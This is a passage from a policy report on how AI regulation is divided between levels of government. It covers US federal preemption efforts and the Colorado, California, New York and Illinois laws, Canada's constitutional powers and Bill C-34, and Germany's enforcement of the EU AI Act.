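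The broadband condition applies to a programme that Congress created in 2021 with about 42 billion dollars to extend internet access. The order would shut listed states out of the "non-deployment" part, the money left after a state has paid for its networks. Conditions on federal money are often lawful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and not be coercive. Congress must also authorise them, and it did not mention state AI laws in the broadband statute. The order directs Commerce to describe how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband, which looks like an attempt to supply the required connection. It also limits the condition to what federal law allows.

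A funding condition that would probably lose in court can still deter a state. Suppose a state expects 150 million dollars and its lawyers see a one in five chance that a court would uphold the condition. The expected loss from keeping its AI law is 30 million dollars, before counting the delay while the case runs. That loss would fall on rural households waiting for a connection, who have no particular interest in an AI law. A governor who thinks the law is worth 20 million dollars to the state may give it up.

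The order also invites agencies to let a state that already has an AI law keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs. The law would stay on the books, so residents would have little reason to suspect that it was not being enforced.

A state also should not rely too much on the order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases of AI, because they apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers are to write. The order's text includes no such exceptions for the task force or the grant conditions, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

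Six months after the order, the threat had not stopped state legislatures. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans. The story found no indication that the administration had withheld money or gone to court, but it missed that the Justice Department had joined the Colorado case in April. It also reported that lawmakers had moved towards narrower bills and away from holding developers responsible for biased systems, the approach that Trump's order criticised most directly.

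### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that applies this ban to AI, an approach the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) traced to Trump's order. The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that steers the system towards an undisclosed goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. On this reasoning, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with the federal ban. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) wrote that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...".

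The conclusion has several problems. The statement is guidance, as the law firm Steptoe noted, and guidance does not have the force of law. A federal agency can preempt state law through a binding rule, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that Congress must first give it the power to do so. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that Congress never gave the FTC this power. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also interpret statutes themselves and do not have to defer to an agency's reading.

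The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also undermines its own claim of conflict, because it says a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully disclosing what its model aims at. If so, a company can obey the state and disclose that it has done so, much as the Florida growers could comply with both sets of rules by leaving their avocados on the tree longer. The FTC would then have only the vaguer argument that state laws obstruct the purposes of a 1914 statute on deception, though that statute has coexisted with state consumer laws for generations.

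Free speech arguments against federal AI rules can also threaten state rules. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that choices in training a model are protected expression and that a federal accuracy standard would make the government an arbiter of truth. The three groups want the FTC to leave state laws alone. But if courts accept their view of training, AI companies could raise the same objection to state laws that dictate how a model must behave.

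The proposed statement changes no law, but it could still make state laws harder to enforce through its effect on companies. Under this theory, complying with state law is no defence in an FTC case, so a company facing conflicting demands from a state and the FTC has a reason to ask the state for leniency or not to offer a contested feature there.

### Colorado retreats before any court rules

Colorado was the FTC's main example, as it had been Trump's. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or substantially influenced, important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and education. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried.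 Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and tell the people affected.

The governor, Jared Polis, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had doubts about the law from the start. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) quotes their warning about a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation", which is also the complaint in Trump's order. Legislators tried to amend the law, failed to agree, and postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

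xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, claiming that it compelled speech, regulated companies outside the state, was too vague and violated equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, arguing only the equal protection claim. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described this as the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI regulation.

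The department made two arguments, summarised in its announcement (Justice Department, 2026). It argued first that requiring developers to prevent disparate impact, meaning unintended differences in results between groups, in effect forces them to discriminate, because they will adjust their systems' outputs by race and sex. It also argued that the law permits discrimination by exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

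The exemption was easier to challenge because it allowed some deliberate distinctions by race. The disparate-impact argument, if correct, would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has imposed liability for unintended disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. A developer can also often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by removing a factor that does not predict job performance. Still, judges have questioned for years whether disparate-impact rules are constitutional, so Colorado had reason to take the claim seriously.

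The case was put on hold before any judge decided it. On the day the department intervened, Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the court for the pause. According to Proskauer, a law firm, he said in the joint motion that he would not enforce the law "or any legislation replacing or amending" it until he had finished writing the rules. A magistrate judge approved the pause three days later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explained that the pause protects companies from penalties and investigation for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

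Senators then introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than three weeks after the department stepped in.

The lawsuits were one of several reasons Colorado replaced its 2024 law. The Colorado House Democrats said that the replacement drew on the work of a task force the governor had convened, which had met for six months, so the work began well before xAI sued. The state's two most senior officials on the subject wanted a narrower law regardless of the lawsuits, and the old law's start date was approaching. The federal intervention made the old law more expensive to defend and gave its critics another argument. It had a more definite effect on enforcement, since Weiser's promise covered a replacement that did not yet exist.

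The new law applies to technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. From 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must notify people when they use such a system for a consequential decision. A person who gets a bad result is entitled to a plain explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data and a human review. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years. The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action.

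The replacement law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) pointed out. In terms of the five accountability gaps, Colorado kept its measures against missing information but dropped the company's duty of care. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a woman, she will learn that a program was involved, and the company's records may help her. She will have to bring her own claim under ordinary discrimination law, which is generally applicable (it binds everyone and does not single out AI). The new statute divides fault between developer and deployer in such a case but gives her no new right to sue.

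Colorado's law still has substance. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares it with California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which begin on the same day. California's rules cover only businesses above certain size thresholds and only systems that substantially replace human judgment. Colorado's law also covers nonprofits, small firms, and tools that assist a human, provided the output affects the decision.

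The replacement law also removed most of what the federal government had objected to. The Justice Department's disparate impact argument was directed at a duty that no longer exists, as was much of the FTC's proposal, which appeared seven weeks after Polis signed the new law. xAI could still argue that requiring notices and documentation compels speech, but its experience in California suggests that a disclosure law is harder to stop.

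The dispute has since moved to the rules that Weiser must adopt by 1 January 2027. He held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between final rules and compliance. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that such a policy statement does not bind future enforcement. Critics of the FTC could make the same objection to its proposal. Soon after the law was signed, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case could still delay the law's start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for 1 January.

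Of the three states xAI sued, only Colorado had its law suspended, and it had agreed to the pause. California and Minnesota opposed suspension in court, and their laws stayed in force. The comparison is rough because the laws differ and Colorado also faced the federal government.

### The frontier laws, and the states that rely on them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a power outage or a large-scale hack.

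California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Although California objects to federal preemption, the law bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules of their own on the same risks.

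New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further by requiring an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, Governor J.B. Pritzker has signed the bill and the audits will be annual.

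These laws would have done little about a case like Tumbler Ridge. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident with a listed cause, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. The shooting fell below that threshold. The law also does not require companies to report a user's violent messages to a chatbot, so a company could comply without calling the police.

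Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and states without any depend on California for information and enforcement as well as for statutory wording. The companies send their incident reports to a California office, which can withhold them from the public, and California's attorney general decides whether to bring a case. Vermont could pass an identical law, which after *Ross* and *Exxon* would have a fair chance of surviving a Commerce Clause challenge, as Illinois evidently expects of its own law. But Vermont would need engineers who can understand a safety plan, and a company that disliked the law could stop selling there at little cost. New York and Illinois have large enough markets that leaving them would be expensive.

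Vermont's residents benefit from California's rules and Illinois's audits for free, but they can't vote in either state. If California narrowed its law within a couple of weeks, as Colorado did, they would lose that protection.

Private litigants also rely on California law. The Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 advocacy groups sued leading AI companies to freeze new models, alleging that the companies cannot prevent catastrophic harm and are breaking the state's law. A freeze would affect users in every state, including those whose legislatures have never debated the question.

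## Checking who holds the power in Canada

Unlike an American state, a Canadian province may legislate only on the subjects in its own list. The Constitution Act, 1867 lists federal subjects in section 91 and provincial ones in section 92, and courts treat the two lists as covering everything. Brideau and Brosseau (2019) explain in *The Distribution of Legislative Powers*, a guide for members of Parliament, that any new subject must therefore fall under an existing power. AI is in neither list, so lawyers have to argue about which heading covers it. Cities have only the powers that their province delegates to them.

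| Power | Holder | What it could support on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law, s. 91(27) | Ottawa | Bans on dangerous conduct or products | Needs a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose such as safety or health |
| Trade and commerce, s. 91(2) | Ottawa | Rules for AI sold across borders | Mostly stops short of trade inside a province |
| National concern, from the opening words of s. 91 | Ottawa | Rules on a problem that provinces cannot solve separately | Courts accept few subjects |
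| Property and civil rights, s. 92(13) | Provinces | Contracts, injuries, privacy, consumer protection, professions | Applies only "in the Province" |

"Property and civil rights" covers private law and most ordinary regulation of business, and has little to do with civil rights in the American sense. Courts have interpreted it broadly and "trade and commerce" narrowly.

### The questions a court asks

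*Murray-Hall v. Quebec* (2023) involved every step. Parliament legalised cannabis in 2018 but kept it a crime to grow more than four plants at home. Quebec banned growing any at home. Janick Murray-Hall, a Quebec resident, argued that the province was reviving a crime that Parliament had abolished.

1. What is the law really about? Lawyers call this its pith and substance, and judges look for it in the law's purpose and effects. The Supreme Court of Canada found that Quebec wanted to steer buyers to its state-run shops, where it could control quality and keep cannabis from young people.
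2. Which power covers that subject? Health and trade inside Quebec fall under property and civil rights and under the provincial power over local matters.
3. May both tiers act? Ottawa can treat home growing as a matter of crime while Quebec treats it as a matter of public health, so both laws were valid.
4. Do the two laws conflict? If so, the federal law prevails, which Canadian courts call federal paramountcy. As in the United States, a conflict exists when nobody can obey both laws or when the provincial law defeats Parliament's purpose. Someone who grows nothing obeys both. The Court also found that Parliament had declined to punish small growers without giving them a right to grow.

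A federal permission can still override provincial law if Parliament meant people to rely on it. In *Law Society of British Columbia v. Mangat* (2001), federal law let non-lawyers represent clients for a fee at immigration hearings, while provincial law allowed only lawyers to do such work. The Supreme Court held that the provincial ban did not apply at those hearings because Parliament wanted people to be able to get help from non-lawyers there.

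### A city with a grievance and no authority

In *Rogers Communications v. Châteauguay* (2016), a city near Montreal tried to stop Rogers, a phone company, from putting up a mobile-phone mast. Residents feared the radiation, although the mast would have met the federal limit. The city offered a different site, but that site's owner fought the expropriation, and Rogers decided to build on the original property, for which it had federal approval. The city then used an ordinary planning power to freeze all construction there for two years, and later renewed the freeze.

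All nine judges sided with Rogers. The majority held that the freeze was really about where to put a mast, and the location of radio equipment is a federal matter. The city lost on the first two questions even though it had acted under a provincial planning statute and its residents were sincere.

Justice Clément Gascon reached the same result with reasoning more sympathetic to the city. He accepted that the city was acting on land use and its residents' health, which are provincial subjects. But he found that the freeze damaged the core of the federal power over radio communication, and courts protect that core even when no federal statute conflicts with the local measure. The majority said that this doctrine, called interjurisdictional immunity, would also have defeated the city.

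A city that objects to a data centre's noise or water use is in a stronger position, because buildings and land are local subjects and a data centre is not a radio mast. For chatbots, much depends on whether a court would see the company as part of the communications system or as a business that uses it, which no Canadian court has settled.

### Which power could support a federal AI law

In June 2022, Ottawa tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. It would have made companies assess, reduce and monitor the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the meaning of that term to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025 along with the earlier online harms bill, so no court examined its constitutional basis.

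Scholars examined who held the power to regulate AI, and they disagreed. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, read the bill as a trade law. Its stated purposes included regulating international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and prohibiting conduct that might cause serious harm. The second purpose sounds like criminal law, but the offences mostly punished companies for breaching duties that applied only to AI activity in international or interprovincial trade, so Scassa called the appeal to criminal law circular.

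Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute took the criminal-law element more seriously and thought it endangered the bill. According to Macnab (2023), *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’*, they argued that criminal law may not be able to support a statute that leaves so much to regulations and officials' discretion. One of them, the lawyer Isaac Gazendam, expected any challenge to start with that problem.

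The Supreme Court's past decisions make the warning reasonable but don't prove it right. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a criminal-law scheme that let ministers decide later which toxic substances to restrict. In 2010 it struck down much of a federal scheme for regulating fertility treatment. In 2020 it upheld, by five votes to four, a federal ban on forcing people to take genetic tests. A plain ban, such as one on selling a chatbot that encourages suicide, would be more likely to be upheld than a duty to follow risk procedures that a minister writes later.

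The Toronto researchers preferred either the national concern power or the general branch of the trade power, which covers trade across the whole country, not just transactions that cross provincial borders. Both have strict tests. Daly's *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, an extract from a paper with Mancini, lists five signs that courts have used since *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989) to decide whether a federal law fits the general trade power.

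| What a court looks for | How an AI law might fare |
|---|---|
| A general regulatory scheme | Easy to meet |
| Continuing oversight by an agency | Weak in the 2022 bill, which left oversight to the industry minister |
| Trade as a whole, not one industry | Uncertain, since every industry uses AI but few companies build it |
| Provinces could not pass it, separately or together | Hard for rules on using AI, easier for rules on training |
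| Leaving out one province would endanger the scheme | Plausible, since a developer could move there |

In 2011 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject a national securities regulator. It accepted that some risks in securities markets might justify federal rules, but the proposed act also regulated the day-to-day business of brokers inside each province. Daly recounts a 1980 case in which the Court, by five to four, refused to let Ottawa enforce a federal product standard, its "Canada Extra Fancy" grade, on apples sold within a province. An AI law confined to frontier models would therefore be more likely to be upheld than one that also regulated how landlords in Winnipeg use screening software.

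The national concern power has become a more promising basis for federal AI rules since 2021, when the Supreme Court upheld a federal minimum price on carbon. The majority reasoned that one province's refusal to act would harm the others and that the provinces could not reliably fix this by agreement. This reasoning resembles Oates's argument about carbon dioxide, so it could also support federal rules on training frontier models. The judges also stressed that the power is exceptional, because it permanently enlarges what Ottawa may regulate.

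If Ottawa bases an AI law on its criminal law power, a province can usually add stricter rules, as Quebec did with cannabis. Relying on national concern instead would give Ottawa a more secure law but could leave the provinces less room to regulate. A premier who wants national AI standards should therefore ask which power Ottawa intends to use.

### Bill C-34

The current federal bill is narrower. Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) admitted that "very little" in existing law makes online services prevent harm. The bill covers social media and chatbots, and cabinet could extend some duties to other services that endanger children. It covers a chatbot only if people can use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy, and it has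 more users than a threshold cabinet has yet to set. Cabinet could also include a smaller chatbot of this kind by singling it out as a significant risk. Triage software in a provincial hospital would fall outside the bill.

A company that runs a covered chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that it produces harmful content, including incitement to violence and encouragement of children to harm themselves;
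- make it break off at once when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available;
- reduce the risk that it poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages violence, or manipulates users into an attachment that isolates them;
- publish a safety plan that assesses these risks and how well its measures work.

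A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the duties and could demand documents, hold hearings, send inspectors and issue orders. A company that broke the act would face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Defying an order would be an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$20 million or 5 percent.

As British Columbia complained, the bill does not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, and each safety plan would have to describe the company's own criteria for doing so, "if any", so a company with no criteria could say so and still comply. The guidelines would cover cases where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, even if the danger is not imminent. That is a lower threshold than the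 one OpenAI applied before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the guidelines had existed in June 2025, they might have advised OpenAI to call the police, but the company could lawfully have ignored the advice.

Parliament has made reporting compulsory before. Since 2011, federal law has required internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, and C-34 leaves that duty in place. Threats are harder to define than images, which may explain the softer wording, but not why even the clearest threats are covered only by a guideline.

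The bill would also do little for provincial budgets. Penalties go to the federal treasury, and cabinet may charge the companies for the Commission's running costs, so Ottawa could regulate at little expense. That removes one of the budget reasons for inaction in the first section's worked example, but only for the federal government. Meanwhile, the crisis rule would send more people to mental health services. Ottawa funds the national suicide line, but the provinces run most of the care a caller might go to next.

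A province suing a chatbot company could not count on the Commission's files either. The bill's information-sharing provisions name federal bodies and people the federal minister designates. Companies may mark trade secrets and technical information as confidential, and almost no court could admit that material as evidence unless the Commission released it.

C-34's own constitutional basis is not entirely clear. It defines social media by its purpose of enabling communication across provincial or national borders, which points to the federal power over communications, but its definition of a chatbot mentions only communication over the internet. The bill gives the Commission more than 30 separate powers to make regulations, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary. If Ottawa defended the chatbot duties as criminal law, it would therefore face the objection that the Toronto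 researchers raised in 2023.

The House of Commons has not yet passed the bill. Its heritage committee planned hearings from the week of 16 November, and on 1 December Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that by 5 December one day of testimony remained, that amendments were due in the new year, and that the governing Liberals have the majority to decide which ones pass. The Senate must then approve the bill. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quoted an opposition member telling the House that the government expects the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. On that estimate, if the bill became law in spring 2027, the regulator might not be ready until well into 2028.

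### Can a province act alone?

Provinces have the clearest authority over their own use of AI. Scassa points out that federal law cannot constitutionally regulate a provincial government's in-house systems, so if a health ministry builds its own triage tool, only the province can write the rules for it.

Quebec has gone further and regulated private companies. Since September 2023, a business that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision has had to tell the person affected. On request, it must explain the main reasons. It must also give the person a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The rule is weaker than Colorado's new law in one respect, because a company can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

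Ottawa exempts most business activity within Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia from the federal privacy statute because those provinces have similar laws. The arrangement is partly political, since Quebec announced in 2003 that it would challenge the federal statute in court and later dropped the case. The 2022 AI bill had no such exemption, and Scassa noted that some Quebec companies would have had to follow both governments' rules on anonymising data.

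Manitoba's plan to keep young people off social media is a harder test of provincial power because it would regulate the service itself. The best precedent for the plan is *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. Most of the advertising was on television, which is under federal jurisdiction, but the Court treated the ban as consumer protection that affected broadcasters only incidentally. A company opposing Manitoba would cite *Châteauguay* and argue that, unlike an advertising rule, deciding who may hold an account affects the core of a communications service.

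The Charter of Rights and Freedoms is a separate constraint on both levels of government. The advertising ban survived a free-expression challenge by three votes to two, and a ban on accounts restricts what children themselves can say and read. MediaPolicy.ca considers even the federal version vulnerable on this ground.

C-34 could also create a conflict with Manitoba that does not exist today. The bill would set a minimum age of 16 for some social media accounts but let the Commission exempt services that protect children well enough. If Manitoba banned children from a service that the Commission had exempted, the company could rely on *Mangat* to argue that the ban defeated Parliament's purpose of rewarding safer design. Manitoba would reply that, like the cannabis rule, the exemption only lifts a federal restriction, so it gives the company no right to sign up children.

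Existing law supports Ujjal Dosanjh's proposal for a provincial duty to report threats to the police more than British Columbia's preference for national rules might suggest. The province already requires hospitals to tell the police about gunshot and stab wounds. Manitoba has required people to report child sexual abuse images since 2009, before Parliament imposed its own duty on internet companies. In *Chatterjee v. Ontario* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a province to seize the proceeds of crime, so a provincial law may aim to reduce crime without counting as criminal law.

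The main risk is that a court would see the duty as criminal law anyway. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Nova Scotia's ban on private abortion clinics because the province was really trying to suppress something it thought wrong. A reporting law would be safer if it regulated chatbot companies as businesses, with licences or civil penalties, and stated that its purpose was to protect residents. Whether provincial or federal, the law would still need to survive a privacy challenge, because it would compel companies to hand users' private messages to the police.

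A province can sometimes regulate an AI company based elsewhere. In 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial privacy commissioner's order against Clearview AI over its collection of British Columbians' photographs, even though the American facial-recognition company had left Canada. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the province is harder than winning such a ruling. The court's reasoning also would not let a province control how a company trains a model in California, only what the company offers to people in the province.

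Once C-34 is in force, a chatbot company could argue that Parliament deliberately chose guidelines instead of a duty to report, and that a province may not overrule that choice. The argument is weak because a company could obey both governments by reporting every case the guidelines describe. A province could weaken it further by copying the bill's threshold, so that provincial law required only what the federal regulator already recommended.

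## Checking who holds the power in Germany and the devolved United Kingdom

A German Land has less room than a Canadian province to argue about which heading of the constitution covers AI, because the European Union has already legislated. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, a kind of EU law that directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It rests on the EU's power over the internal market, and its first recital states that member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. In American terms, this is ceiling preemption with a few savings clauses. One of them lets member states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from police cameras. Laws not specific to AI, including those on data protection, policing and product liability, still apply.

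An official in a Land therefore starts by asking which government enforces which part of the Act.

### Who enforces the AI Act

| Enforcer | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | General-purpose models, and some systems built on them |
| Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and post | AI systems of private companies and federal bodies, unless the law names someone else |
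| BaFin, the federal financial regulator | AI used directly in regulated finance, such as credit scoring |
| Existing product-safety authorities, many of them run by the Länder | AI inside machines, medical devices, toys and similar products |
| Authorities that each Land chooses | AI that the Land's own public bodies supply or use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising |

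A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Its developer must document it and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Only the Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

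The EU widened the Commission's role this summer. As amended, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for a list of AI systems as well as for models. In a letter to the Länder, the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) described the original proposal as covering certain systems based on general-purpose models and systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. The proposal targeted cases where one company makes both the model and the system. Under that wording, the Commission would oversee ChatGPT, and a Land whose residents it harmed would have to complain to the Commission.

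The remaining rules concern particular uses. The Act bans a few, including software that reads pupils' emotions in school and software that predicts crimes from a person's profile alone. It lists others as high-risk, such as grading exams, ranking emergency patients and many police uses. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system.

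### Later dates for the high-risk rules

The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply to most uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a notice of the political deal in May, lists education and law enforcement among the uses covered by that date. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

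The delay was partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

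Someone running a school or hospital has a different complaint: the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Suppose the hospital in the first section, whose software put a seriously ill woman at the back of the queue, were in Cologne. The Act would treat the software as high-risk, but the provider would have no high-risk duties until December 2027, or August 2028 if the software counts as a medical device. For systems that public authorities are already using by then, the deadline is August 2030.

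### The Länder try to give the job away

The German Länder spent nine months trying to hand power to a higher level of government, whereas American states and Canadian provinces usually want power that the higher level holds. In October 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament where the Länder governments sit, resolved that the EU or the federation should enforce the AI Act. The federal cabinet nevertheless approved a bill in February 2026 that left the Länder two large tasks. Their product-safety authorities would check AI inside the products they already inspected, and each Land would supervise its own public bodies.

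The parliamentary paper *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (Bundestag, 2026) sets out the dispute in the Bundesrat's statement of 27 March and the federal reply. The Länder feared that many separate authorities would read the Act differently, examine the same system several times and compete for the same few specialists. Police systems worried them most. They also cited tax software, because they divide the work of writing it and all use the same programs, so under the bill up to 16 authorities could each assess the same program. The Bundesrat wanted an assessment made in the Land that wrote the program to be valid in every Land.

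The federal government answered that one authority should examine a machine and the AI inside it together, because nobody can judge the risk of one without the other. Companies had also asked to keep the inspectors they knew. Because the Länder are states in their own right, the government saw serious constitutional objections to a federal agency supervising their ministries or police. German constitutional law also forbids mixed administration, in which federal and Land authorities decide the same matter together. A new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur may therefore advise Land authorities but not decide for them.

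The constitutional argument is strong against compulsory federal control but weaker against a voluntary arrangement. The Bundesrat had suggested letting a Land transfer the task to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. The government promised to examine this idea and the one about tax software, but the section of the act that allocates the tasks includes neither. The Bundesrat exaggerated, however, when it complained that the bill provided for federal supervision only of federal bodies' AI. The Bundesnetzagentur also supervises most private companies, including employers that use hiring software.

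The two sides also disagreed about money. The government forecast that the act would cost the Länder and municipalities 33.1 million euros a year, or about 2 million per Land, plus a one-time setup cost of 28,000 euros. The Bundesrat replied that the setup figure, which comes to 1,750 euros per Land, did not reflect reality. The government stood by its forecast, which it had extrapolated from Länder that carry out 76.5 percent of this kind of inspection. It also refused to pay, because under Article 104a of the constitution each tier bears the cost of its own tasks, and enforcing EU law is in principle a task of the Länder. That matches half of Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence, since the government that operates the policy pays for it, although the Länder had tried to refuse the task.

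After the Bundestag passed the bill, a Bundesrat committee recommended a fundamental rewrite on 26 June and proposed calling the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers (*Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, Bundesrat, 2026). The full Bundesrat decided against mediation on 10 July (Bundesrat, 2026). Mediation would have delayed the bill and might have changed it, but the bill did not need the Bundesrat's consent, so a Bundestag majority could have overridden a final objection. The act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

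The act partly addresses the fifth accountability gap, where nobody knows which government to hold responsible. Anyone can send a complaint about AI to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward it to the right authority and tell the person which one that is. The act does less to enforce duties on public bodies. No authority may fine a Land ministry, school or police force for breaking the AI Act. Before acting on a breach, an authority must normally tell the ministry responsible for that body and let it comment. Fines would only move money between public budgets, but without them, a Land's enforcement against itself depends on how independent it makes its supervisor.

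Staffing may matter more than any of this. Moraht (2026) found in a press report, *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("Supervision without supervisors"), that the federal government planned no further posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on digital services and platforms, although the agency now enforces four new sets of digital rules. A Land can ask the agency whether a program its police want to buy counts as high-risk, but only under an agreement that the Land ministry will provide the money and the posts.

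### Where a Land decides for itself

In education and policing, a Land decides which systems its own staff use, and police data-analysis software is the best-known example.

Hesse's police use hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It links separate police databases, so an officer can enter a name and see connections to people, cars, addresses and earlier cases. Hesse and Hamburg each passed a statute allowing such analysis. Civil-liberties campaigners challenged both, and in February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held the provisions unconstitutional. The court accepted that police may analyse data in this way, but found the statutes' grounds for doing so far too broad. If the analysis can reveal a great deal about a person, police may use it only when there is a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty. If a Land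 wants a lower threshold, its parliament must restrict the data and the methods.

The Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's provision with immediate effect. It let Hesse keep using its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023, and Hesse amended it that summer. Baden-Württemberg's parliament approved the use of such software in 2025. Each Land could therefore make a different choice within the Court's limits. The AI Act will add to those limits, and its high-risk rules will apply if the software uses AI to profile people during an investigation.

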